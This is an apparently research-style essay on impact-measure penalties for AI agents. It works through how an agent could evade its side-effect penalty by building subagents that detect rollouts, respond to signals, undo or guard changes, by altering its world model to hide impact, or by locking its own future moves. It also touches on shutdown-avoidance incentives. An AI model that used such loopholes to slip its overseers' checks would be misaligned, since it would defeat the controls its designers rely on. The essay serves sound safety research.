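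It also needs the present to outweigh the future, so that an agent won't break a rule now for the sake of later rewards. In the preprint's appendix, Nayebi says the weights alone can ensure this only up to a discount factor of 1/3, and suggests clipping the rewards for higher discount factors. The true limit is about 1/11, because the fourth weight has to outweigh all later rewards, including those from the three larger weights, and the first weight must be clearly larger than the third. The examples in the debate about subagents use discount factors of 0.9 or more.

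If someone tampers with a successor, it may no longer have the goals it inherited. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof builds an agent that misbehaves if and only if a given program halts, so a general test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a subagent that waits until after those steps to misbehave would pass.

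## Whether a subagent can tell the rollout from the real course of events

Under a rollout baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for a subagent when it builds the subagent, and the size of the penalty depends on futures the agent imagines at that moment. If the subagent can tell these rollouts from the real course of events, it could be harmless in every rollout but not in reality, and the penalty would cover only the harmless behavior. Armstrong thinks an agent could often arrange this. Krakovna doubts that a subagent could look harmless in every rollout without actually doing nothing.

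### What the agent imagines

With attainable utility, the agent imagines following a fixed rollout policy, π₀, for some number of steps j, then dropping that policy and pursuing one of the auxiliary rewards as well as it can. The definitions in Krakovna and colleagues keep these two parts separate. The agent repeats the calculation for every j and every auxiliary reward.

In the standard version, π₀ is to do nothing. An agent that has built a subagent does nothing afterwards, as the rollout assumes, but it never pursues an auxiliary reward. A subagent could therefore take it as a sign that it is in the real world if the agent departs from π₀ or never switches to an auxiliary reward. World-variable measures involve no such switch, because the number of crates out of place depends only on the state that the rollout reaches.

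### When the agent departs from the rollout policy

In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong lets π₀ be any policy and assumes that the subagent knows which policy the agent is following. The agent programs the subagent to keep the attainable utilities at their baseline values as long as the agent follows π₀ or switches from it to an auxiliary reward. If the agent does anything else, the subagent knows that it isn't in an imagined future and can work freely.

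In the yard with four crates, suppose the designer chooses walking back to the shed as a more sensible rollout policy than standing still. The baseline still replaces the agent's last action with a no-op, the penalty counts crates out of place, and γ is 0.9. At step 0 the agent builds a subagent that watches it for one step, then leaves the crates alone if the agent sets off for the shed and starts moving them if the agent stands still.

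The agent walks to the shed in both rollouts, so no crate moves in either and building incurs no penalty. At step 1 the agent actually stands still, so the penalty is zero and stays zero while the agent idles. The subagent moves the crates at steps 2 to 5, which earns the agent 2.79r without penalty. Counting crates doesn't help, because the forecast is correct about what would happen if the agent walked to the shed.

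Armstrong describes such a subagent as almost unrestricted. The one remaining constraint comes from the j = 0 term, which uses the real state immediately after the subagent's construction, so the subagent must not have disturbed anything by then. It can easily meet this constraint by waiting before it starts, as it would under a stepwise baseline without rollouts.

Armstrong's stricter variant, the step-by-step comparison, doesn't solve this problem. He introduced it because it was unclear how early the subagent would learn which auxiliary reward the agent would pursue. The variant requires the subagent to match the baseline at every imagined step, but only until the subagent sees the agent depart from π₀.

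Armstrong later concluded that designers should use the same policy for the baseline step and the rollouts. In the yard, the baseline at step 1 would then be a step towards the shed. If the agent stood still instead, the penalty would compare a future in which the subagent moves four crates with one in which it moves none. That comparison gives 3.10, or 2.79 after discounting, so the agent would incur a penalty of 1 for each unit of crate-moving it gained. The agent could avoid later penalties only by actually walking to the shed, and then the subagent would see the same thing in reality as in the rollout.

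### Sending a signal

The standard penalty already uses the same policy of doing nothing in both places, so an idle agent gives its subagent no sign that the rollout is over. In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong first tried to get around this by having the agent signal to the subagent, either by replacing one no-op with a slightly different action or by attaching a message to its action that it wasn't following π₀. He expected a signal with a very small impact to incur a very small penalty, after which the subagent would be almost unconstrained.

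The weakness of this idea is that the signal is itself an action, so the agent has to compare it with a no-op. Suppose the subagent in the yard waits for a nod. Building the subagent incurs no penalty, because the imagined agent never nods and the subagent never starts. But when the agent nods at step 1, the rollout after the nod contains four misplaced crates, and the rollout after a no-op contains none. The nod itself barely disturbs the yard, but the penalty also covers what the subagent does in response, so it is again 3.10, or 2.79 after discounting.

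A reader posting as Gurkenglas raised this objection to a later version of the argument, in which the agent signals by spinning on the spot. Armstrong corrected the argument and conceded that with no-op rollouts the subagent would never be completely free.

Armstrong's concession holds for any signal the agent chooses to send, since the agent could have withheld it and the rollouts compare those two choices. The subagent also can't use an outside event, such as a clock striking noon, to tell the rollout from reality if the agent's model predicts that event, because it happens in the rollout too. The subagent could use an event missing from the model. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent which measures impact with its own world model has an incentive to alter that model until its actions appear harmless, and they found little research on the problem. Such an agent could leave the clock out of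 its forecasts and tell the subagent to start at noon. The concession therefore depends on a reasonably complete model that the agent hasn't altered to hide its impact.

### When the agent never pursues the auxiliary reward

Even with a perfect no-op forecast, the rollout still differs from reality because the agent in the rollout switches to an auxiliary reward. The subagent can't tell the rollout from reality while the agent is idle, but it can recognize the switch as soon as the agent moves.

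Suppose the yard has a gateway three steps from the agent and a bell one step beyond it. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for the agent's first ring of the bell, discounted by 0.9 per step, so the agent's attainable utility is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The agent builds a subagent that occupies the gateway from step 1 onwards. The designer could measure impact by whether the gateway is blocked or by the agent's ability to ring the bell. This table gives the penalty for building the subagent under no-op rollouts.

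| Deviation measure | Subagent never moves aside | Subagent moves aside if the agent approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the gateway is blocked | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attainable utility of the bell | 0.66 | 0 |

A subagent that moves aside in time leaves the agent's ability to ring the bell unchanged. But the agent never approaches, so the gateway stays blocked for everyone else. The world-variable measure detects this because the gateway is also blocked in the rollout. Attainable utility doesn't, because it measures what would happen if the agent set off for the bell.

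No-op rollouts therefore fully constrain a subagent only when the designer combines them with a world-variable measure. With attainable utility, the subagent faces roughly the same limits as under a fixed baseline. It mustn't actually collect the auxiliary rewards, but it can become more powerful.

Gurkenglas suspected that this was circular, because the subagent's behavior depends on whether the agent is pursuing the auxiliary reward in the best way, but the best way depends on what the subagent will do. Armstrong answered that the agent knows the subagent's program, having written it, and that the two can agree on a clear signal. In the gateway, the subagent can follow the rule "move aside if the agent approaches" without working out what the agent wants. Armstrong also suggested letting the subagent read the agent's mind. Gurkenglas objected that standard formal models place the agent's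 thoughts outside the environment, where no other machine can observe them, but thought that a version without mind-reading could achieve much the same.

### Holding many values constant

The gateway has only one auxiliary reward. Krakovna's main objection, in the comments on *(In)action rollouts*, is that a subagent would have to preserve the baseline value for every auxiliary reward and every rollout length. She couldn't see how it could do that except by doing nothing.

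Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards by default. With that many, the original rule would give the subagent 30 values to match, one average per reward. The stricter variant would give it 300 if a designer compared the rollouts at ten moments.

Armstrong replied that the difficulty depends on how early the subagent can tell what the agent is doing. If it learns at once which reward the agent will pursue, it can prepare for that reward alone. If it has to wait until the switch, it must remain able to control many rewards at once. No-op rollouts put it in the harder position, because an idle agent reveals nothing about its next goal. Armstrong concluded that the penalty would favor subagents that quickly gained control over the auxiliary rewards, which is the kind of power that designers hoped to discourage.

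Krakovna's objection is correct if there is one auxiliary reward for reaching each possible state. Suppose nothing in the yard changes by itself. Without a subagent, an idle agent is already in its baseline state, so the reward for being there is worth 1. With a subagent, the yard is in some other state and the agent needs at least one step to get back, so the reward is worth at most 0.9, however the subagent responds. The deviation therefore can't be zero.

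The penalty can be very small. If the yard has a million possible states, a deviation of 0.1 on one reward adds only one ten-millionth to the average, and the agent only needs a penalty smaller than the one for other useful plans. Krakovna's objection is much stronger when the subagent does something irreversible. If it burns a crate, every auxiliary reward that requires the crate becomes worthless, and no response can restore it. The number of auxiliary rewards therefore matters less than how many the subagent would affect in ways it couldn't compensate for.

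### An agent that has to land

If no-op rollouts are the hardest to tell from reality, designers might keep using them. They are still the usual choice, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a scenario in which the agent does nothing as the common baseline in research on side effects. The argument against them is that they poorly predict what happens when an agent keeps acting. For example, the rollout for the jumping agent of Lindner and colleagues never includes the landing.

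In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), describes a car that has to accelerate towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The no-op rollout contains a collision, so the agent is penalized for hitting the pedestrian even if it intends to stop. As with the open front door, the agent then has no reason to prevent the harm, which here would mean braking.

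By contrast, the no-op forecast is accurate for an agent that builds a subagent and then idles. No-op rollouts therefore work best when an agent delegates in the way that worries Armstrong, and worst when it does its own work. A more realistic default, such as driving with the traffic, would forecast ordinary work better. But if the designer used it only in the rollouts, the agent could release its subagent by standing still, as in the shed example.

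Turner suggested another default in the comments on Vika's post. He would replace the no-op in the stepwise baseline with a less capable policy trained to represent what normally happens. By Armstrong's reasoning, the rollouts would have to follow the same policy. After building a subagent, the agent would then have to follow it too, or be penalized for the effects of departing from it.

Lindner and colleagues prefer the agent's current policy, at least for the rollout that follows its action. With that policy, the rollout for an agent that jumps could include its landing. They regard inaction as the logical choice for the baseline rollout. Armstrong accepts that a subagent couldn't distinguish a rollout of the current policy from reality, because the agent imagines what it is actually going to do. The most realistic rollout is therefore also one of the hardest to recognize, and the trade-off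 between realism and difficulty of recognition applies only to policies that the designer fixes in advance.

The agent's own policy has a different drawback. When an agent moves the crates itself, the penalty counts some of them more than once. At step 0 its plan includes all four crates, for a penalty of 3.44. At step 1 the plan still includes the three crates it hasn't moved, so they are counted again in a penalty of 2.71. The next two penalties are 1.90 and 1, and the discounted total is 8.15. An agent that builds a subagent plans to idle afterwards, so it is penalized only once.

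The table compares the total discounted penalties for the designs discussed here. In the last column, the agent builds whichever subagent serves it best.

| Rollout after the agent's action | Baseline step | Agent works alone | Agent builds a subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | no-op | 3.44 | 3.10 |
| Walk to the shed | no-op | 3.44 | 0 |
| Walk to the shed | a step towards the shed | 3.44 | 3.10 |
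| Follow the agent's own policy | no-op, with an idle rollout | 8.15 | 3.10 |

With the agent's own policy, building is better whenever β is more than about 7% of r, compared with 10% without any rollouts. So a rollout that the subagent can't recognize may still give the agent a strong reason to delegate.

Krakovna's post describes a possible way to avoid this repeated counting, in which the agent would compute a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of its own policy with an inaction rollout. In the yard, working alone would then incur a penalty of 3.44 and building 3.10, in proportion to the rewards. In a comment, she suggests choosing the length of both rollouts at random, which would also make it harder for a subagent to wait until just after the comparison. However, the agent would need a complete model of its environment, whereas no-op rollouts require it to predict only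 what happens when it does nothing. It would also have to keep to its original plan, because a single penalty at the start can't cover a subagent that it decides to build later.

### What would settle the question

Little remains in dispute for world-variable measures with no-op rollouts, but neither Armstrong nor Krakovna has a proof for attainable utility with many auxiliary rewards. Krakovna needs a lower bound showing that, for some practical set of auxiliary rewards, any subagent that gains a given amount of power adds at least a certain amount to the penalty for building it. Armstrong needs a general construction in which the subagent's power keeps growing while the penalty stays below that of ordinary useful work. The bound would have to include the penalty incurred during construction, which Armstrong's argument omits by letting the agent build the subagent in a single action.

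A gridworld experiment could test the same question on a small scale. The agent would have one extra action, which builds a robot running a program the agent chooses from a list. Some of the programs would respond to the agent's latest move. An exact planner would find the agent's best plan under each rollout policy, first with one auxiliary reward and then with five, 30 and several hundred. If the agent stopped building powerful robots as the number of rewards increased, the result would support Krakovna. If it still built them with several hundred rewards, there would be evidence for Armstrong's worry beyond worlds with a single red button.

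The experimenters wouldn't need a general definition of a subagent, because they would know which action builds one. The formal model in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) similarly assumes a known set of actions that create agents that don't reliably accept correction. Its reward function penalizes those actions directly, without rollouts. In the gridworld, the list of programs would matter more. An agent that could choose only among crude programs might give up building because none of them could satisfy 30 rewards at once. That result would be weak evidence about an agent that could write its own programs.

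## Whether a subagent lowers the penalty by undoing or preventing changes

The subagents discussed so far make changes that the penalty misses. A subagent could also lower its builder's penalty by keeping the world close to the baseline, either by undoing changes (offsetting) or by stopping others from making them (interference). Krakovna and colleagues tested single agents for both faults, and their results suggest which baselines would give an agent a reason to build such a subagent.

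### The sushi and vase experiments

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state and corrects the table by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Its rate of random exploration fell from 1 to 0 over the first 9,000, and after that it always took the action it rated highest. For each design, the experimenters tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300, kept the one that worked best and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scored behavior on a scale the agent couldn't see, where 1 was ideal and 0 meant the agent had shown the fault.

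They compared the starting-state and inaction baselines and the stepwise baseline with rollouts. They combined each with relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability, an older measure that depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state.

In the sushi world, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square. Two routes are equally short, but one knocks the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to prefer either route. Agents penalized with relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because they removed the dish to keep the customer from eating it, and close to 1 with the other two baselines. The unreachability penalty never caused interference, but only because the agent couldn't restore the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always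 at its maximum and couldn't affect the choice of route.

In the vase world, the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking a vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Every measure did well with the starting-state baseline, in which the vase is whole, and with the stepwise baseline. Of the eight versions tested with the inaction baseline, in which the vase breaks, five put the vase back on the belt, two left it alone and one sometimes put it back, probably because its training hadn't converged.

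In the two versions where the agent left the rescued vase alone, the measure ignored both gains and delays. After rescuing a vase, the agent can still break it later, so the agent has lost no options and has nothing to offset. Discounting counts the few extra steps needed to reach a state with a broken vase as a small loss, which is enough to make the agent put the vase back. In a passage quoted in *Worrying about the Vase*, Krakovna had earlier linked offsetting to measures that penalize saving a vase as much as breaking one. The experiments show that a measure that counts only losses can also cause offsetting.

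In both worlds the agent loses no task reward by behaving badly, so even a tiny penalty can change its choice. The results therefore show which way each baseline pushes the agent, but not how strongly. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* uses a sushi world in which the agent has to take a longer route to reach the dish. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. It made the detour and took the dish in every episode without a baseline, but never did with an inaction baseline. With a neural network in place of the exact calculation, it took an average of 0.64 dishes per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it.

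The same paper defines an agent as having an incentive to interfere if it would still gain by departing from its default behavior when the task reward is set to zero. The smallest example is a world with two states, which moves irreversibly from the first to the second unless the agent prevents it. Without a baseline, the agent gains by preventing the change if the probability of a future task set in the first state is more than (1 − γ) times the probability of one set in the second, or more than a tenth of it when γ = 0.9.

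### Guards and restorers

None of these agents could build another, so extending the results to subagents is an inference. Suppose a porter, as part of the yard's ordinary business, takes a crate out of its proper place at each of steps 1 to 4. Under the starting-state baseline, an idle agent incurs a total discounted penalty of 30.95 for the porter's work. If the agent builds a guard at step 0 that keeps the porter away from the crates, the penalty is zero. The agent therefore has a reason to build the guard even if it has no task.

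An agent could itself block the porter, but then it couldn't do anything else. The sushi world has only one dish, which the agent can knock off the belt on its way to the goal. In a restaurant with a steady supply of dishes, it would have to choose between standing at the belt and doing its task, unless it had a guard to stand there instead.

The inaction baseline includes the porter's work, so the agent would incur the 30.95 by building the guard. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* supports this with a proof that, in a deterministic world with no task reward, no policy collects more of the future-task reward than the default policy does. The proof applies to every policy, including one that builds a guard.

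The proof doesn't extend to environments with random events. In the paper's example, a person walks into a room and has a 10% probability of knocking over a vase. Suppose the penalty compares the actual number of broken vases with the expected number, 0.1. If the agent does nothing, the deviation is 0.9 when the vase breaks and 0.1 when it doesn't, averaging 0.18. If the agent builds a guard to keep the person out, the deviation is always 0.1, so the average penalty is lower. The paper favors comparing each outcome with what would have happened under the same random events, but gives no way to do this outside a simulator.

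A subagent that puts things back can lower the penalty under either fixed baseline. Suppose the porter is gone and the subagent moves the four crates at steps 1 to 4, then returns one at each of steps 5 to 8. The builder's total penalty falls from 30.95 to 10.64. The agent could get a similar reduction by returning the crates itself, so the subagent mainly saves it time. Under the starting-state baseline, putting things back means restoring the original arrangement, but under the inaction baseline it means arranging things as they would have been without the agent, which could mean putting a rescued vase back on the belt.

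In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue against ruling out interference, because people may need a well-aligned AI to protect them from badly aligned ones, and a method that prevents every large intervention would prevent this too. But the starting-state baseline is a poor way to get this protection, because it gives an agent as much reason to stop a customer from eating as to stop an attack.

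### Returning the crates under rollouts

The stepwise baseline with rollouts passed both tests, and Turner and colleagues' agents also left the rescued vase off the belt under that baseline. But offsetting occurs again once the agent can build a subagent. The table shows the rollout from the step where the agent builds the subagent, for two versions of it.

| No-ops after step 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 and later |
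|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates out of place, subagent leaves them | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Crates out of place, subagent returns them | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted average is 3.10 for the first version and 1.06 for the second, so the agent cuts its penalty by about two thirds if it programs the subagent to return the crates after the agent has received the rewards. If the agent moved and returned the crates itself, its penalty would rise from 3.44 to 5.70.

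The difference arises because the rollout from the building step covers everything the subagent will do, including returning the crates. When the agent moves a crate by hand, the crate stays out of place forever in the rollout, so returning it later counts as a new change.

In the next table, the agent working alone starts at step 0 and the subagent starts at step 1. The penalties under the fixed baselines are divided by ten to put them on the same scale as the others.

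| Baseline | Agent leaves crates | Agent returns them | Subagent leaves crates | Subagent returns them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3.44 | 1.18 | 3.10 | 1.06 |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 3.44 | 5.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise with rollouts | 3.44 | 5.70 | 3.10 | 1.06 |

With rollouts, the agent had no reason to build a subagent, because delegating the work reduced the reward and the penalty in the same proportion. But if the subagent returns the crates, the agent still earns a reward of 3.10r and incurs a penalty of only 1.06β. Building is then better than working alone once β exceeds about 14% of r, and it remains worthwhile until β reaches 2.9r. An agent working alone would stop moving crates at β = r.

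The subagent can reduce the penalty further by returning each crate before it moves the next. One crate is then out of place at steps 1, 3, 5 and 7, which gives a penalty of 0.27 and a reward of 2.70r. The plan is worthwhile for any β below 10r. If the designer compares the rollouts only once, after nine no-ops, both plans avoid the penalty completely, because every crate is back in place by step 8.

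A low penalty seems fair in the yard, which ends up as it began, and the 5.70 for an agent that cleans up after itself looks wrong. In the vase world, however, the same reasoning rewards bad behavior. Suppose the vase will break two steps from now if nobody intervenes. The penalty for building a robot that rescues the vase at step 1 and keeps it safe is 0.81. If the robot instead puts the vase back at step 3 and it breaks at step 5, the penalty is only 0.22. The agent gets the same reward for the rescue either way, so it prefers the robot that lets the vase break.

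The helper can also be a person. A comment on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* says that the stepwise comparison discourages offsetting, but warns that it could also encourage an agent to act through people if their reactions to the agent don't count towards its impact.

### Good and bad offsetting

Whether an agent should undo a change depends on why it made the change. Krakovna, posting as Vika, distinguishes effects that are part of the task from effects that are by-products of doing it. The open front door and the car's speed as it nears the red light are by-products, so the agent should close the door and brake. But the purpose of taking a vase off the belt is to keep it intact, so the agent shouldn't undo the rescue.

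The stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting, which the inaction baseline encourages. Krakovna prefers the inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to protect the results people want. She accepts that designers can't list everything an agent should avoid, but thinks it is reasonable to expect them to specify what the task should achieve.

With rollouts, subagents make both good and bad offsetting possible again. If the agent builds a doorman before it opens the front door, the rollout from opening the door includes the doorman closing it, so the vase in the hall survives and the agent incurs no penalty for a broken vase.

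Armstrong thought the red-light example showed that an impact measure needs some understanding of what things mean, because killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo any delayed effect, and that the deviation measure should determine how much each effect matters. Killing a pedestrian eliminates many more options than startling a pigeon. This answer accounts for the size of an effect but doesn't separate good offsetting from bad, because a rescued vase and a broken one may differ from their baselines by the same amount.

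Lindner and colleagues conclude that none of the existing baselines makes this distinction. They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. If the task is to reach a goal state, the agent shouldn't undo anything that follows from reaching it, but may undo other changes. So the agent shouldn't break the vase, because its safety follows from taking it off the belt, but it may stop the draft in the hall, which doesn't follow from reaching the shop. The test would also work for a subagent, because it doesn't depend on who undoes the change. However, the graph would have to include the subagent's program, and Lindner and colleagues don't yet know how to extend the test to tasks without a goal state.

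Other researchers have accepted the loss of good offsetting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses the stepwise baseline partly because penalties for a single action can keep accumulating under the inaction baseline.

### Rewarding the result

The task reward Krakovna has in mind continues for as long as the task remains done. In the yard, suppose the agent earns ρ per step for each crate that is out of place, which is now the result the designer wants. These are the builder's returns:

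| Baseline | Subagent leaves crates | Subagent returns them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30.95(ρ − β) | 10.64(ρ − β) |
| Stepwise with rollouts | 3.10(10ρ − β) | 1.06(10ρ − β) |

If moving the crates is worthwhile, leaving them where the designer wants them is always better than moving them back. The proposal therefore prevents this kind of offsetting under both baselines, even by a subagent.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. The first is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm caused by the finished state. Under a fixed baseline, the reward for each crate must exceed the penalty for that crate, and the surplus of ρ − β per step can outweigh the penalty for other damage. Suppose the misplaced crates also block a drain and flood the yard. The agent will leave them there as long as the flood penalty is less than the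 surplus.

Their second objection is that many tasks have no finished state. An agent that earns rewards throughout an episode, for example by sorting a continuous stream of parcels, never reaches a state the designer could label as done.

The third is that an agent which keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has a reason to avoid shutdown. Subagents would change this incentive, because if the reward depends only on the vase being intact, the agent could leave a guard beside it. Under the inaction baseline the vase is broken anyway, so a measure that counts broken vases adds no penalty for keeping it intact longer. The guard would protect the vase even from an owner who wanted to throw it away, so rewarding the result can replace an incentive to offset with an incentive to interfere.

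### Restarting the baseline

For tasks where such a reward isn't feasible, Vika's post proposes restarting the inaction baseline every time the agent receives a task reward. The new baseline starts from the rewarded state and continues with no-ops. In a comment, Krakovna stresses that the no-ops are essential, because using the rewarded state alone would be a starting-state baseline. The proposal assumes that rewards are rare and that the designer hasn't added small rewards for partial progress, since each one would restart the baseline.

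A single agent would then behave well in both standard examples. In the door example, the agent gets no reward until it reaches the shop, so until then the baseline has the front door closed and the agent has a reason to close it. In the vase world, the agent gets its reward for rescuing the vase, and the rescued vase becomes part of the new baseline, so putting it back would incur a penalty.

A subagent built before a restart also becomes part of the new baseline. In the yard, the first restart comes at step 1, when the subagent moves the first crate and the agent receives r. After that, the subagent moves the other crates in both the baseline and reality, so an idle agent incurs no further penalty. If the penalty counts only the crates already out of place, the agent incurs a discounted penalty of 0.9 for the first crate and none for the other three.

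Krakovna therefore says that the design still needs inaction rollouts whenever the baseline restarts and when the episode ends. Suppose the rollout comparison replaces the ordinary one at each restart. At step 1, the rollout from the actual state includes the subagent moving the remaining crates, while the rollout from the old baseline has no subagent. The penalty is 3.44, or 3.10 after discounting, as under the rollout baseline. But if the subagent will later return the crates, the discounted penalty is again only 1.06. Restarting the baseline stops the agent from doing the offsetting itself, but the agent still benefits from programming a subagent to do it.

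If the agent instead gets a single reward when all four crates are out of place, the baseline restarts only at step 4. The total penalty is 7.33 if the subagent leaves the crates and 5.30 if it returns them. The reduction is smaller because the inaction baseline has already penalized the agent for the first three steps.

The restart also changes the incentive to stop a subagent. Suppose the agent again earns r for each crate, and switches the subagent off at step 3, after two crates have been moved. In the latest baseline, the subagent goes on to move the other two. The agent incurs a penalty of 1 at step 3 and 2 at every later step for preventing half the damage, and the discounted total is 13.85. With an ordinary inaction baseline, switching the subagent off would have reduced the penalty. A measure that counted only increases in misplaced crates would avoid this penalty, but it still wouldn't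 give the agent a reason to intervene.

### Penalizing only the final state

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, propose a penalty that depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel give its form. If dₜ is the distance between the actual state and the baseline state at time t, the penalty for the next step is

γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ

When the distance grows enough, this is a penalty, and when the distance shrinks, it is a refund. With discounting, each distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. The first is zero because the agent hasn't done anything yet, so after T steps the total is

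γᵀd_T

Griffin and colleagues prove that the penalty's size depends only on the final impact. They report that the penalty prevented side effects in a range of gridworlds while still letting the agents finish their tasks.

With a fixed baseline, this penalty is the same whether the agent or a subagent returns the crates, and it totals zero if every crate is back in place at the end of the episode. This removes the anomaly in which an agent received a penalty of 5.70 for cleaning up after itself. However, any disturbance also goes unpenalized if somebody reverses it in time, even if the yard was unusable for most of the episode.

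Discounting weakens the penalty in long episodes. Four crates left out of place add 4 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.49 to the penalty if the episode lasts 20 steps, but only 0.06 if it lasts 40. An agent that can prolong its episode can therefore reduce its penalty without returning anything. The penalty also doesn't count changes that happen after the episode ends. A vase that is still moving along the belt at the last step counts as intact, unless the designer adds a rollout from the final state.

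The choice of baseline still matters, because the inaction baseline encourages offsetting and the starting-state baseline encourages interference. The stepwise baseline would be worse than either, because the agent could do anything and still bring the final distance to zero by making its last action a no-op.

### Testing whether undoing helps

The gridworld with a building action, proposed above as a test of rollouts, could also test these predictions. The programs the agent could build would include a guard, a robot that finishes the task and leaves the result alone, and one that later undoes it. Experimenters could run the agent in the sushi world, the vase world and a world with a front door. If the arithmetic is right, the starting-state baseline should lead the agent to build guards for the sushi, and rollouts should lead it to build both the doorman and the robot that puts the vase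 back.

Such an experiment would show what agents build, but researchers would also need a way to judge whether the result is good. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner et al., 2022) offers one. In its setting, the agent starts with an imperfect reward and learns the true objective later. The best policy balances the imperfect reward against the ability to complete a range of future tasks. Turner et al. tested this formulation in two gridworlds by scoring agents on the true objective.

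Researchers could apply the same method to subagents by revealing the true objective at an unpredictable time and scoring how well the agent can then pursue it. A doorman should raise the score, and a robot that lets the vase break should lower it. Krakovna's case would be much stronger if rewarding the result gave high scores in both worlds without leading the agent to build guards that resist the owner. If it did lead to such guards, the result would favor the causal test of Lindner and colleagues, provided someone could build the graph.

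Success in a gridworld still wouldn't show that a designer could use the inaction baseline elsewhere. Schimpf and Fluri point out that the future-tasks method has to simulate the default course of events from the moment the agent starts, so its errors accumulate for longer than those of methods that restart from the previous step. A subagent that undoes its work months later would be compared with a forecast that is also months old.

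## Whether the fault lies in subagents or in any limit on future actions

The loopholes described so far need a second machine, or at least a helper, but Armstrong came to think that an agent could avoid the penalty without one. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, he traces the problem to the definition of the penalty. If the penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, the agent can get around it by restricting its own future actions, perhaps with a physical lock, a line of code or a door that closes behind it. On this view, building a subagent is only the clearest way to do this, and the one that gives the agent the finest control over what it gives up.

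His first example is the gridworld where the agent starts eight steps from the red button and the penalty counts only gains over a fixed baseline. The agent avoids the short corridor because it could turn there and press the button almost immediately. If it first disables its own ability to turn while walking, it can take the short corridor without a penalty. At γ = 0.9, the task reward is then worth 0.387, compared with 0.229 if it spends five turns building a subagent, so an agent that can restrict itself this easily has no use for the subagent.

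### Paying to lose a move

In July 2020 Armstrong worked the idea out in another gridworld, this time with the stepwise baseline. A robot earns a task reward the first time it stands on a blue button, and the only auxiliary reward is for standing on a red one. Let both rewards be 1. The robot starts seven steps from the red button and can reach the blue one by two routes:

- The short route takes eight moves. The first four lead to a junction three squares north of the red button, and the other four lead away again.
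- The long route takes 46 moves. It leads the robot up to 30 steps from the red button before bringing it back to within seven.

The penalty counts gains and losses alike, so every step towards or away from the red button adds to it.

The robot's third option is to start by blocking itself from moving south for a fixed number of turns. Setting the block takes no time, and the robot can still follow the short route because that route contains no southward moves.

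Suppose the block lasts 12 turns. Without it, the robot could reach the red button in seven turns, so its attainable utility is 0.9⁷ = 0.478. With the block, the best it could do is walk to the junction, wait for the block to expire and go south, arriving on turn 15, which gives 0.9¹⁵ = 0.206. The block therefore incurs a penalty of 0.272. Walking to the blue button then adds no further penalty, because the remaining wait shrinks just as fast whether the robot walks or stands still.

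| Plan | Task reward | Penalty before weighting | Total at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.430 | 0.320 | 0.110 |
| Long route | 0.008 | 0.233 | −0.226 |
| Block southward moves, then short route | 0.430 | 0.272 | 0.158 |

At β = 1.5, the short route alone is worth −0.05, so a robot that couldn't block itself would stay where it is. Blocking itself raises the total to 0.02, so the robot walks past the red button.

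These figures discount the penalties as well as the reward. Armstrong discounted only the reward and used a block of more than 30 turns. His method gives penalties of 0.50 for the short route, 0.87 for the long one and between 0.45 and 0.48 for the block. Discounting the penalties too makes a block that long worse than taking the short route, so the robot has to choose a shorter block. The incentive remains, but it depends more on the details than his example suggests.

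### Wanting to bind oneself

Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to narrow its own choices later. People do this when they expect to be tempted. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would otherwise steer towards the sirens.

The robot's case is odder, because it would never have gone south and takes the same eight steps with or without the block. But attainable utility measures a hypothetical trip to the red button, and the block slows that trip and keeps its length from changing as the robot walks. Because the penalty is calculated from those hypothetical moves, the robot gives them up even though it would not have made them.

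Armstrong's general objection to time-inconsistent agents is that others can exploit them. At β = 1, anyone who controlled the block could charge the robot up to 0.048 for it, even though the robot would take the same route.

### The same lock under every baseline

Armstrong found the same incentive under the starting-state and inaction baselines, so it does not arise only because the stepwise baseline moves with the agent. Under those two baselines, the robot's attainable utility is 0.478 at every step, so the robot would want to make sure it could never reach the red button in fewer than seven turns.

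Suppose it fits itself with a brake that does exactly this. Whenever the robot heads for the red button, the brake delays it so that the trip takes seven turns, even from the junction. These are the discounted penalties for the short route:

| Baseline | Without the brake | With the brake |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | 0.623 | 0 |
| Inaction | 0.623 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.320 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 0.320 | 0 |

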